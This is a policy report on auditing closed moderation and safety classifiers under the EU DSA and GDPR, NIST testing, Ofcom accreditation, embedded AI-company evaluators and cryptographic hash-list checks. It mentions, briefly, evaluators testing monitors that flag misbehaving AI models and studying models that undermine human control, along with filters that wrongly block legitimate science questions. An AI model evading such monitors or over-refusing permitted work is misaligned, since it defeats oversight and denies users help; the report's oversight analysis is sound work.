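### Applying for data on a hate-speech classifier

Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes two kinds of access under Article 40. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. For anything else, they need a regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" and request the data on their behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out this procedure and took effect on 29 October 2025.

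A team at a Dutch university might want to know how well a video platform's hate-speech classifier handles Turkish comments. It would need a random sample of flagged comments to measure precision, and unflagged comments sorted by score to estimate recall. For each comment, it would want the score, the threshold, the model version, any human decision and the outcome of any appeal, but it would not need the commenter's name.

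The team applies through an online portal. If the platform has its EU base in Ireland, as most large ones do, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on the application. The team may apply through the Dutch regulator instead, but it only gives an opinion. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons.

The regulator will check that every applicant belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests. It will also check who is funding the work and whether the team will publish its results free of charge. The project must help people understand a "systemic risk" in the EU or judge the measures against it. A study of hate speech should qualify, since the DSA's list of risks includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights.

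The harder tests concern the data. The team must show that it needs everything it requests. For example, it could explain that removed comments are no longer public, that a few thousand labels are enough for the estimate, and that the chosen months include a change of model. It must also identify security and privacy risks and describe how it will reduce them. Platforms must publish catalogues of available data, but researchers may also request data that isn't listed.

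If the regulator agrees, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with start and end dates and the conditions of access, and publishes a summary. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. According to Prighter's copy of the law, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must also propose another way to meet the request.

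In this case, the platform might argue that exact scores near the threshold would help people write hate speech that gets through. The regulator would consider how likely and serious the harm was, and whether the conditions of access already prevented it. It has 15 days to decide. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands unless the platform goes to court. If every step takes its normal maximum time, nearly eight months could pass between the application and the end of mediation.

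For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system in which researchers can analyse the comments but not take them away. Each researcher has a personal login, and the system records what they do. The system must have enough computing power for the project. The platform must supply documentation such as changelogs, and it can't forbid standard analytical software unless the reasoned request includes that restriction.

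This arrangement complicates a test that depends on human judgement, because the Turkish speakers who label the comments would have to work inside the system. Only vetted researchers may enter, so the team would probably have to name each labeller in its application. Either the platform or a third party may run the system. If the platform runs it, it could learn from the logs what the researchers are looking for before they publish.

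The team would still depend on the platform to draw the sample honestly. The team could reduce this risk by supplying the random numbers used to select comments, and by comparing the platform's totals with the public database of statements to users.

### Decisions, scores and the model itself

The comments and scores in this example show what a classifier did, but they do not let anyone run it on new text. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists platforms' duty to give researchers access to data separately from their duty to explain their algorithms to regulators.

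| Material | Vetted researchers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and removed posts, scores, appeal outcomes | Yes, if the study needs them | Yes |
| Model versions, changelogs, thresholds | Probably | Yes |
| Results of the company's own tests | Probably | Yes |
| Training data and labelling instructions | Unclear | Yes, where appropriate |
| Answers to the tester's own test sentences | Unclear | The Commission can demand access to the system |
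| Weights and code | No clear right | The Commission can order access |

The "probably" entries rest on the delegated act's introduction, which gives "data on algorithmic or other content moderation systems" and changelogs as examples of what researchers may request. Neither the act nor the DSA defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this gap by taking the word to mean aggregated, anonymous datasets that they have prepared in advance. A table of monthly removals would fit that description but could not be used to measure precision.

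A request under Article 40 for a classifier's answers to new test sentences might fail for a different reason. The AutoMod researchers created new evidence by sending Twitch thousands of messages. A platform asked for such evidence could reply that it does not have the data, because nobody has yet run the sentences through its model. A researcher might answer that the law lets regulators choose among many forms of access, but this reading is untested.

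Regulators have wider powers to examine a model than vetted researchers do, but they have to protect business secrets. They may therefore learn why the model makes a certain error without being free to publish the explanation. Vetted researchers have promised to publish their findings.

### The first year of applications

Before the system opened, 103 researchers told Coimisiún na Meán in a 2025 survey that they planned to apply within a year and expected to make 602 requests, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then on the list.

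*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications, a request for TikTok data submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Among other things, it asked for content that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules, which would also help someone test a classifier. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after finding that it failed five of seven tests.

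Some of the reasons were formal. The researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities but did not prove their status, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The more substantive reasons were that they had not justified the amount of data and the time frame, shown that they could keep the data secure, or explained how they would publish results without exposing personal information. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the criticism and conclude that an application is a legal procedure, for which a university needs its lawyers and security staff. The advice is fair but favours large universities over small groups that may know more about a particular language or community.

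Progress was slow for others too. In May 2026 the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Around June, the law firm Matheson wrote that it still expected the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request soon. No vetted researcher appears to have published error rates for a moderation classifier yet.

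The Commission's enforcement has focused on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X had misled users with its blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. X's terms forbade scraping, even by researchers who have a right under the DSA to collect public posts. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researcher access.

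X sued in February 2026 to annul the decision (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*). It also proposed remedies, which the EU accepted in July, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). In September the US Justice Department asked to join the case on X's side, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The General Court does not appear to have ruled.

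If the Commission wins, researchers will find it easier to collect posts that stayed online, which will help them estimate recall. They will still need vetted access to see what a classifier removed. Researchers may not be able to enforce these rights themselves because, as Peers notes, EU case law has not settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the DSA.

### The trade-secret objection

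A company can spend years building a good classifier. It has to collect examples, pay people to label them, write and revise the labelers' instructions, and learn from mistakes on live traffic. A rival that obtained the scores for a large set of posts could skip most of that work by training its own model to reproduce them, without the original weights. If competitors can copy safety tools cheaply, companies have less reason to invest in them, and users may end up with worse protection.

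The damage would also be permanent, because a trade secret, unlike a patent, loses its protection once it becomes generally known. A university probably could not compensate a platform for the loss. Even an honest researcher might later take a job with a competitor and remember which features worked.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects this interest. It covers information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A classifier's weights and a carefully labelled dataset would usually qualify. But the directive allows disclosures that other EU laws, including the DSA, require. The delegated act's introduction says that commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get access, not an automatic ground for refusal. A platform that fears copying can ask for a secure environment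 or a confidentiality agreement, but it has to back up its claim.

The legal answer works well for the hate-speech study, because the team needs several thousand scored comments and would read them on a system that prevents copying. The limits on copying matter because the small number of comments is not complete protection by itself. Wei and colleagues trained a useful classifier on only about 11,000 comments. The legal answer is weaker for weights and training data, which would be worth far more to a rival and are not needed for a study of error rates.

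Large companies have also challenged the DSA's duties more broadly. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission*, Amazon contested its designation as a very large platform, citing its freedom to conduct a business and its right to property. The General Court ruled against Amazon in November 2025, and the company has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

### What a flagged person can ask for

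The GDPR gives individuals a separate right that does not depend on research credentials. If a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

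A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The company might instead explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If it believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.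 Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The same reasoning applies to content classifiers. Suppose a platform automatically suspends a shop owner's account for hate speech. To give a useful explanation, the platform might tell the owner that three posts scored above the threshold, that one word accounted for most of the score in two of them, and that the account would have stayed open without those two posts. This goes well beyond the reasons the DSA requires, and it would help the owner write a convincing appeal.

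The ruling covers only solely automated decisions, which limits how many flagged people can use it. A platform can avoid the duty by having a moderator make a real decision on each flag, but a moderator who approves everything the software suggests should not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be the decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. A platform that always follows its classifier is in a similar position, even if a person formally approves each decision.

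The decision must also affect the person significantly, as losing an account that provides their income probably would and losing one rude comment probably would not. Cases in between are harder to judge. Under EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in September, a system that chooses what users see may make a "decision" in this sense, notably when the consequences are serious. By the same logic, a classifier that demotes a journalist's posts without notice might too.

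In July 2024, before the Austrian ruling, the Amsterdam District Court had already ordered X to explain why it had restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account. Mekić had posted criticism of the EU's message-scanning plans. The court treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for his work.

Explanations like these could help people evade a filter, since a user who is told that one word was decisive knows what to leave out next time. One explanation reveals little, but an organised group could collect hundreds. The procedure for trade secrets offers a partial solution, because an authority can see the full explanation and decide how much of it the user should get.

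An explanation also covers only the person's own case. The shop owner may learn why the classifier flagged her posts, but not how often it wrongly flags others. A campaign group could gather explanations from many volunteers and look for patterns, as researchers could with donated ChatGPT conversations. But the volunteers would mostly be people who felt wronged, so their cases could reveal types of error but not the error rate.

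### Privacy as a reason to open and to refuse

The GDPR entitles a flagged person to an explanation, but it also makes it harder for researchers to study flags on other people's posts. Posts about hate often reveal the writer's religion, ethnicity or sexuality, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Removed posts are even more sensitive because the platform has marked them as possibly illegal, perhaps wrongly, and a leak could cast suspicion on people who did nothing wrong.

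The delegated act deals with privacy mainly before the platform receives a request. The regulator checks the researchers' legal basis for using personal data and their assessment of the risks, and it can consult the data protection authority. A request with a weak privacy plan may therefore never reach the platform. Once the regulator approves a request, the platform is legally obliged to provide the data, which gives it the justification that the GDPR requires. Privacy as such is not one of the two grounds on which the platform may then object, so it can't refuse simply by citing the GDPR.

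Privacy rules can also lead platforms to delete the evidence researchers need. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a platform may delete removed posts after the time for appeals has passed. It could then truthfully tell the regulator that it no longer has them. A team studying last year's classifier may find only counts of removed posts, and a regulator that expected such a study would have to ask the platform in advance to keep a sample.

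Data protection authorities have their own reasons to want error rates. The site Mondaq reports that their draft guidelines warned that errors on very large platforms can harm reputations and lawful speech. The draft concluded that voluntary scanning for illegal content may require a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. EDRi (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed this attention to errors and asked the authorities to stress that complying with the DSA does not by itself make the use of personal data lawful. An impact assessment would be a natural place to record precision and recall, but companies do not have to publish it.

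Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that the contract will bar researchers who get access from sharing the data outside their team, so a journal's reviewers can't check the labels. The team could publish its labelling instructions, its code and the counts for each bin, which would let others check the arithmetic. To check whether the Turkish comments were hateful, another team would have to apply for access itself, and the platform would need to have kept the comments.

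## Outside testers for closed systems: NIST, Ofcom and evaluators at AI companies

The EU's rules give researchers access to data that a platform already holds, but probably no way to run new tests on the model that produced it. An outside body can sometimes run such tests, or check the developer's own tests, while the model stays secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, does this for software that estimates people's ages. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom will be able to order platforms to use detection software once it has been accredited as accurate enough. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

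### How NIST tests age estimation

Age-estimation software guesses how old people are from photographs of their faces. It doesn't judge content, but websites can use it to keep children away from adult material, and its makers keep their models secret. NIST asked for entries in September 2023 and has accepted new ones ever since. The test has four steps:

1. The developer adapts its software to a standard interface. NIST asks it to perform tasks such as estimating a person's age or deciding whether someone is above a given age.
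2. The developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code.
3. NIST runs the program on photographs that the developer has never seen, with a limit on how long it may spend on each one.
4. NIST compares the estimates with the ages in official records and publishes the errors under the developer's name, broken down by age, sex and region of birth.

NIST has a sequestered test set, meaning test data hidden from developers, of about 11.5 million photographs, according to Biometric Update's *ROC set new highs in NIST biometrics testing for age estimation*. The photographs come from government files, including immigration applications, border crossings and police mugshots. Keeping them hidden stops developers from training on them and protects the people in them, who did not volunteer for software testing. *FATE*, a slide presentation on NIST's testing programme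 (Hanaoka, 2025), describes its face benchmarks as free, "black box" and "IP-protecting", meaning that they also protect developers' intellectual property.

Companies also submit too rarely to learn much about the hidden photographs from their scores. The German company Dermalog had made only four submissions by May 2026.

### From the first results to the latest

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, May 2024) reported the first results. None of the six developers that entered was clearly the best. The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average gap between a person's estimated and true age in either direction. On about six million visa photographs, the lowest error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in NIST's previous test in 2014. Errors were nearly always larger for women than for men, and NIST did not know why.

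By October 2024, a newcomer, the French company Idemia, had taken the lead with an average error of about 2.75 years on both application and border photographs (Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*). This figure can't be compared directly with the 3.1 years, because it comes from different photographs and gives equal weight to each sex at each of 13 ages. In later rounds, the leader varied by group. Yoti had the lowest error for ages 13 to 16 in August 2025 (Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*), and ROC had the lowest for South Asian women, 2.5 years, in February 2026 (Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). The product with the best overall average may therefore not be the best choice for a website that mainly needs to keep out 15-year-olds.

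An average error of two or three years is far too large to separate people of 17 from people of 18. Shops deal with a similar problem by asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, and NIST tests the software under the same rule, called Challenge 25. It counts a false positive when the software judges someone who is under age to be 25 or older. (Unlike a false positive in content moderation, this one lets a child through, so it is closer to a miss.)

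Dermalog had the lowest such rate in May 2026, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If 10,000 children tried to buy alcohol from a website using this software, it would let through about 170 of them without asking for proof of age. The seven-year margin also means that many adults in their early twenties have to show identification.

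### Did public testing make the software better?

Biometric Update reports that average errors and the gaps between demographic groups are falling among the newest entries. Public results give developers a reason to improve, because buyers can see which products do well, and companies such as ROC advertise good scores. The detailed breakdowns also show developers where their software is weak.

But the best error on visa photographs had already fallen by 1.2 years between 2014 and 2024, when NIST wasn't testing age estimation. Image recognition improved greatly in that decade, and new laws on age checks created a market for the software. Some of the later progress also came from companies that had not taken part in the first round, such as Idemia, rather than from better versions of the same products. Entry is voluntary, so a company with a poor product can stay out, which makes the published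 results look better than the market as a whole.

It is plausible but not yet proven that the NIST trials have speeded up progress as well as making it visible. A stronger study would follow successive versions from the same developers on the same photographs, then compare them with products whose makers never entered the trials. NIST already has the data to follow the versions, but someone would need to test the other products for the comparison.

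### Applying the method to harmful content

NIST has an unusual advantage because nearly everyone in its photographs has a recorded date of birth. Hate speech has no comparable record, and the auditors of Perspective disagreed with the label in 13% of the errors they read. A public tester could still publish its labelling rules, have several people judge each post and report how the ranking of products changes under a stricter or looser definition. Buyers could largely ignore the dispute over labels if one product ranked first under every definition. If the leader changed with the definition, they would know that their choice depended on how they defined hate speech.

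Hate speech also changes faster than faces do. NIST could use the same visa photographs in 2014 and 2024 to measure how much the software had improved, but a hate-speech collection that old would miss a decade of new slurs and coded phrases. The tester would have to replace part of the collection regularly, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. One solution is to run every product on both the old and new collections at each changeover. If all the scores drop by about the same amount, the new collection is probably just harder.

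The third difficulty applies to age estimation as well. NIST's specification describes the entries as "prototype algorithms", and nothing in the procedure ensures that a company sells the version it submitted. The time limit rules out programs far too slow for commercial use, but a developer could still submit a version that is somewhat slower and more accurate than the one its customers get. With a content classifier, the tester also never sees the platform's own threshold and rules. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove which model is running.

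Test conditions matter too. The people in NIST's photographs were applying for visas or crossing borders and had no reason to try to look older, unlike a teenager who wants to buy vodka. Similarly, a classifier's score on a tidy collection of sentences may overstate how well it works against people who are trying to avoid it.

NIST's method suits child abuse images better than any other kind of harmful content, because experts have already confirmed what many of the images show. The closed server that François and colleagues proposed would work much like NIST's method. Britain had a chance to put a similar system into law.

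### Britain's accreditation scheme

The *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom issue a Technology Notice to a platform or search engine. A notice can require the company to use accredited technology to find terrorism content posted publicly, or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content sent publicly or privately. It can also require the company to make its best efforts to develop or find its own technology for CSEA content.

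The accuracy of this technology is especially important when it scans private messages. The EU's temporary rules allow companies to do this, and the British law could force them to. While Parliament was debating the bill in 2023, a minister said that Ofcom could order such scanning only if it was technically feasible and the technology had been accredited. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, calls the accreditation requirement "a crucial safeguard for privacy".

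According to Ofcom, three steps must come before it can order a company to use a particular tool. Ofcom advises the government on minimum standards of accuracy, the government approves and publishes them, and then Ofcom or a body it appoints accredits the tool against them. Ofcom must also obtain an expert's report on the service and warn the company before issuing a notice.

The first two steps took almost three years. Ofcom consulted on its proposals from December 2024 to March 2025 and published its advice on 8 May 2026. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Ofcom does not appear to have accredited any tool or issued any notice since then. Ofcom can order a company to develop new technology before any tool is accredited, but what the company builds must meet the published standards.

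### An audit instead of a test

Ofcom recommended accreditation by audit and rejected compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). In such an audit, the assessor examines evidence about how the developer built and tested its tool, whereas in NIST's trials the tester produces the evidence.

There is a good case for the audit, because few organisations may lawfully hold child abuse images and an independent test would depend on access to their collections. Hash matching, image classifiers and programs that look for grooming in conversations would also each need separate test data, and terrorism content would need more. An auditor can also check things that a single test would miss, such as whether the developer retests its model after each update. This is useful for content that changes quickly,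 because a test shows only how well a tool worked on the day it was tested.

However, an auditor who relies on the developer's tests misses whatever those tests don't measure. OpenAI's model card revealed its classifier's weakness on images of Black children because the company had broken down its results by race. A developer that had never done so could have the same weakness and not know to report it. The auditor could refuse accreditation until the developer ran the analysis, but the developer would still choose and label the images. Two tools could therefore pass the same audit and differ widely in how much abuse they miss.

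Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation raised problems that affect both audits and tests. A tool may perform worse on older phones with less memory or processing power, and an outside developer may be unable to test it on the service where it will run. A platform also couldn't use accreditation to predict what share of the tool's flags would be wrong, because that depends on how common abuse is on that platform.

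The expert's report on each service could partly fill this gap if Ofcom asked for a trial on real traffic. Companies could run the tool silently for a month, have reviewers check a sample of its flags and take no action against anyone. But this would mean scanning people's private messages to find out whether scanning them is justified. A trial on a public part of the service would be easier to defend but less informative about private messages.

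### The fight over what evaluators may publish

AI companies also run risk classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers to block help with tasks such as making biological weapons. Such requests are probably rare, so, as with child abuse images, most flags may be wrong and fall on people such as students, nurses and biologists. But a single miss could help someone kill a great many people, so a company has good reason to accept many wrong flags.

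In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much greater access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

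The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Some of this concern is reasonable, since an evaluator may see training methods that took a company years to develop. But another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Details of how a company trained a safety classifier are one example.

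Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by the 8th. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

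### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the main terms.

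| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company equipment and internal tools | Varies by project, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Scope | Anthropic's own assessments of risk | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can have confidential information removed |
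| Delay | METR's first report appeared a week after its work ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Veto | None | None over whole reports, but some subjects are off limits |

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR's first results under the new arrangement show that a company without a veto can still limit what the public sees. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to late October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.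 Readers therefore can't check the reasoning behind the estimate.

METR could still publish a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

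The older terms looked much worse on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they made only minor changes after its feedback. However, they had based the review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but it also gives the company more reasons to redact that evidence.

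OpenAI's terms vary between its partners. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one set of terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI will spend six weeks examining the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say which requests for access OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can hear complaints about the restrictions.

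Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless the company formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule reduces the risk of publishing rumors as fact, but an employee who knows about a problem may be unable to get it into the report without the company's help.

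OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that talking with employees helps evaluators find their blind spots, yet only two of the four groups seemed free to do so. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

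### Do the agreements cover the filters?

The announced projects mostly don't cover the filters that users encounter. METR's published work at Anthropic concerns the speed of AI research and the danger that a model will act against its developers' wishes. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Neither company has announced that an outsider will measure how often its filters block harmless questions or miss dangerous ones. SecureBio would be a natural choice to test Anthropic's filter for biological risks, but Anthropic does not appear to have announced such a test.

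The closest match is METR's planned work on OpenAI's monitors, which Mowshowitz describes. The monitors flag signs of misbehaviour in an AI model's actions, and like any other risk classifier they produce misses and false alarms. METR and OpenAI have carried out one exercise to look for weaknesses in a monitor and have provisionally agreed on another. The results should show how well OpenAI can detect a misbehaving model, but not how often ChatGPT refuses biologists' legitimate questions about viruses.

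For GPT-5, OpenAI had earlier arranged outside tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work or attack computers. Such tests can show why a company needs a filter, but they don't measure how often the filter makes mistakes.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI companies' safeguards, but it depends on their cooperation. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The US government had also asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It dropped that request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

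An evaluator working inside a company could test a filter quite cheaply. It would need a set of dangerous requests written by specialists and a larger set of harmless ones from fields such as medicine, microbiology and chemistry. If the filter blocked none of 3,000 harmless microbiology questions, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it wrongly blocks fewer than one such question in 1,000. The public report could give the error rates for each field and leave out the dangerous requests, which readers would not need to see to understand the results.

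However, the evaluator would find it hard to keep the test secret from the company. In NIST's trials, the developer sends its model to the tester, but an evaluator at an AI company uses the model on the company's own systems. OpenAI, for instance, will supply the devices and infrastructure for Transluce's staff, and a company that runs the computers can normally record what people send through them. Once the company has seen the questions, it can train its filter on them, so the evaluator would need new questions for each test or a private system that kept no records.

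### Who pays, chooses the test and controls publication

| | NIST | Ofcom | Evaluators at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | US taxpayers | Unclear | Some evaluators take a fee from the company; others take only free computing |
| Who chooses the test | NIST | The government sets the standard; the developer supplies much of the evidence | The company and the evaluator agree on the scope |
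| Who controls publication | NIST | Ofcom | The evaluator, subject to redactions |
| Can a developer stay out? | Yes | Yes, but a platform may have to use an accredited tool | Yes |

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. Transluce also refused a fee but let OpenAI cover its computing costs.

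An evaluator that refuses fees is under less pressure from the companies it tests, but it may still soften its criticism without being asked. If it specialises in advanced AI, it has few companies to evaluate, and each can decide whether to invite it back. NIST depends much less on the goodwill of any one developer, because others will still enter its tests if one withdraws. A permanent right of access, with a regulator choosing the evaluator, would give METR or its successors some of the same independence.

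Evaluations at the AI companies are harder to compare than NIST's, because NIST runs every entry on the same photographs, whereas the AI companies have agreed to different projects with different rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The testing methods are also new. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

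METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could test both companies' filters with the same questions and publish the error rates side by side. Neither company would have to reveal how its filter works, but both would have to agree in advance that error rates are not confidential. Otherwise, a company could declare its error rate a trade secret after seeing it.

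## Cryptographic checks on a secret list or model

When outside evaluators such as METR do the testing, the public still has to trust somebody who has seen the secret. Cryptographers have worked on ways for people to check certain claims about a secret list or model without seeing it. Much of the work on lists responds to a plan that Apple announced in August 2021 and never carried out.

Apple wanted to compare the photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, with a list of known child abuse images. It planned to use private set intersection, a method that lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing anything else, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) explains. In outline, the system would have worked like this:

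1. Apple scrambles the fingerprints of the known images with a secret key and puts the scrambled list on every iPhone.
2. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it and attaches an encrypted voucher.
3. Apple's servers can open the vouchers only for photos that match the list, and only once an account has passed a set number of matches.

The list had to be secret because offenders could otherwise check which of their images it covered. An attacker can also sometimes turn a fingerprint back into a rough copy of the picture, as *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes. But the secrecy meant that iPhone owners couldn't tell whether the list contained only abuse images. A government looking for people who had saved a certain protest photo could have pressed Apple or its partner NCMEC to add its fingerprint, and nobody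 outside would have noticed.

Apple promised to use one list worldwide and to include only fingerprints supplied by child-safety groups in two separate jurisdictions. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique by security researchers, points out that this safeguard depended on Apple being able and willing to enforce it. Apple also suggested that an outside organisation could verify the list, but did not name one. In August 2023, Apple said it had dropped the plan because it could not build the system without endangering users' security and privacy.

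### Three guarantees about a hash list

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three checks for systems like Apple's.

Outside groups would certify the list. For example, three child-safety organisations in different countries could each check it against their own records and sign it. Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of moderation on encrypted services, explain that the scheme uses threshold signatures, which are valid only if enough of the groups take part. A phone could reject any list without a valid signature, so Apple could no longer add a protest photo alone. The groups could still agree to add one, perhaps under pressure from their governments, and they could all miss the same mistake.

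The operator could also prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. One way is to scramble the picture's fingerprint with the same secret key, publish the result and prove that it used the right key. Anyone can then see that the result does not appear in the scrambled list. Nobody else learns the key, so they cannot use it to test other pictures.

A proof that an image is not on the list helps only if someone thinks to ask about the right image, and a cropped version may have a different fingerprint. The operator also can't answer every request, because failing to produce a proof would tell an offender that the image is on the list. Someone therefore has to decide which requests are legitimate, and critics of the system may not trust that person either.

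Finally, users would learn, after a delay, if the system had wrongly matched their photos and revealed them to the company. The delay could give the police time to investigate real matches before suspects find out. Of the three guarantees, this would help most with measuring errors. Researchers could ask users to report the notices, which would also cover people who never appealed, unlike Meta's count of reversed decisions.

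Scheffler and colleagues call their protocols practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs for private matching. They also acknowledge that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. None of the three guarantees shows how many altered copies of known images the system misses.

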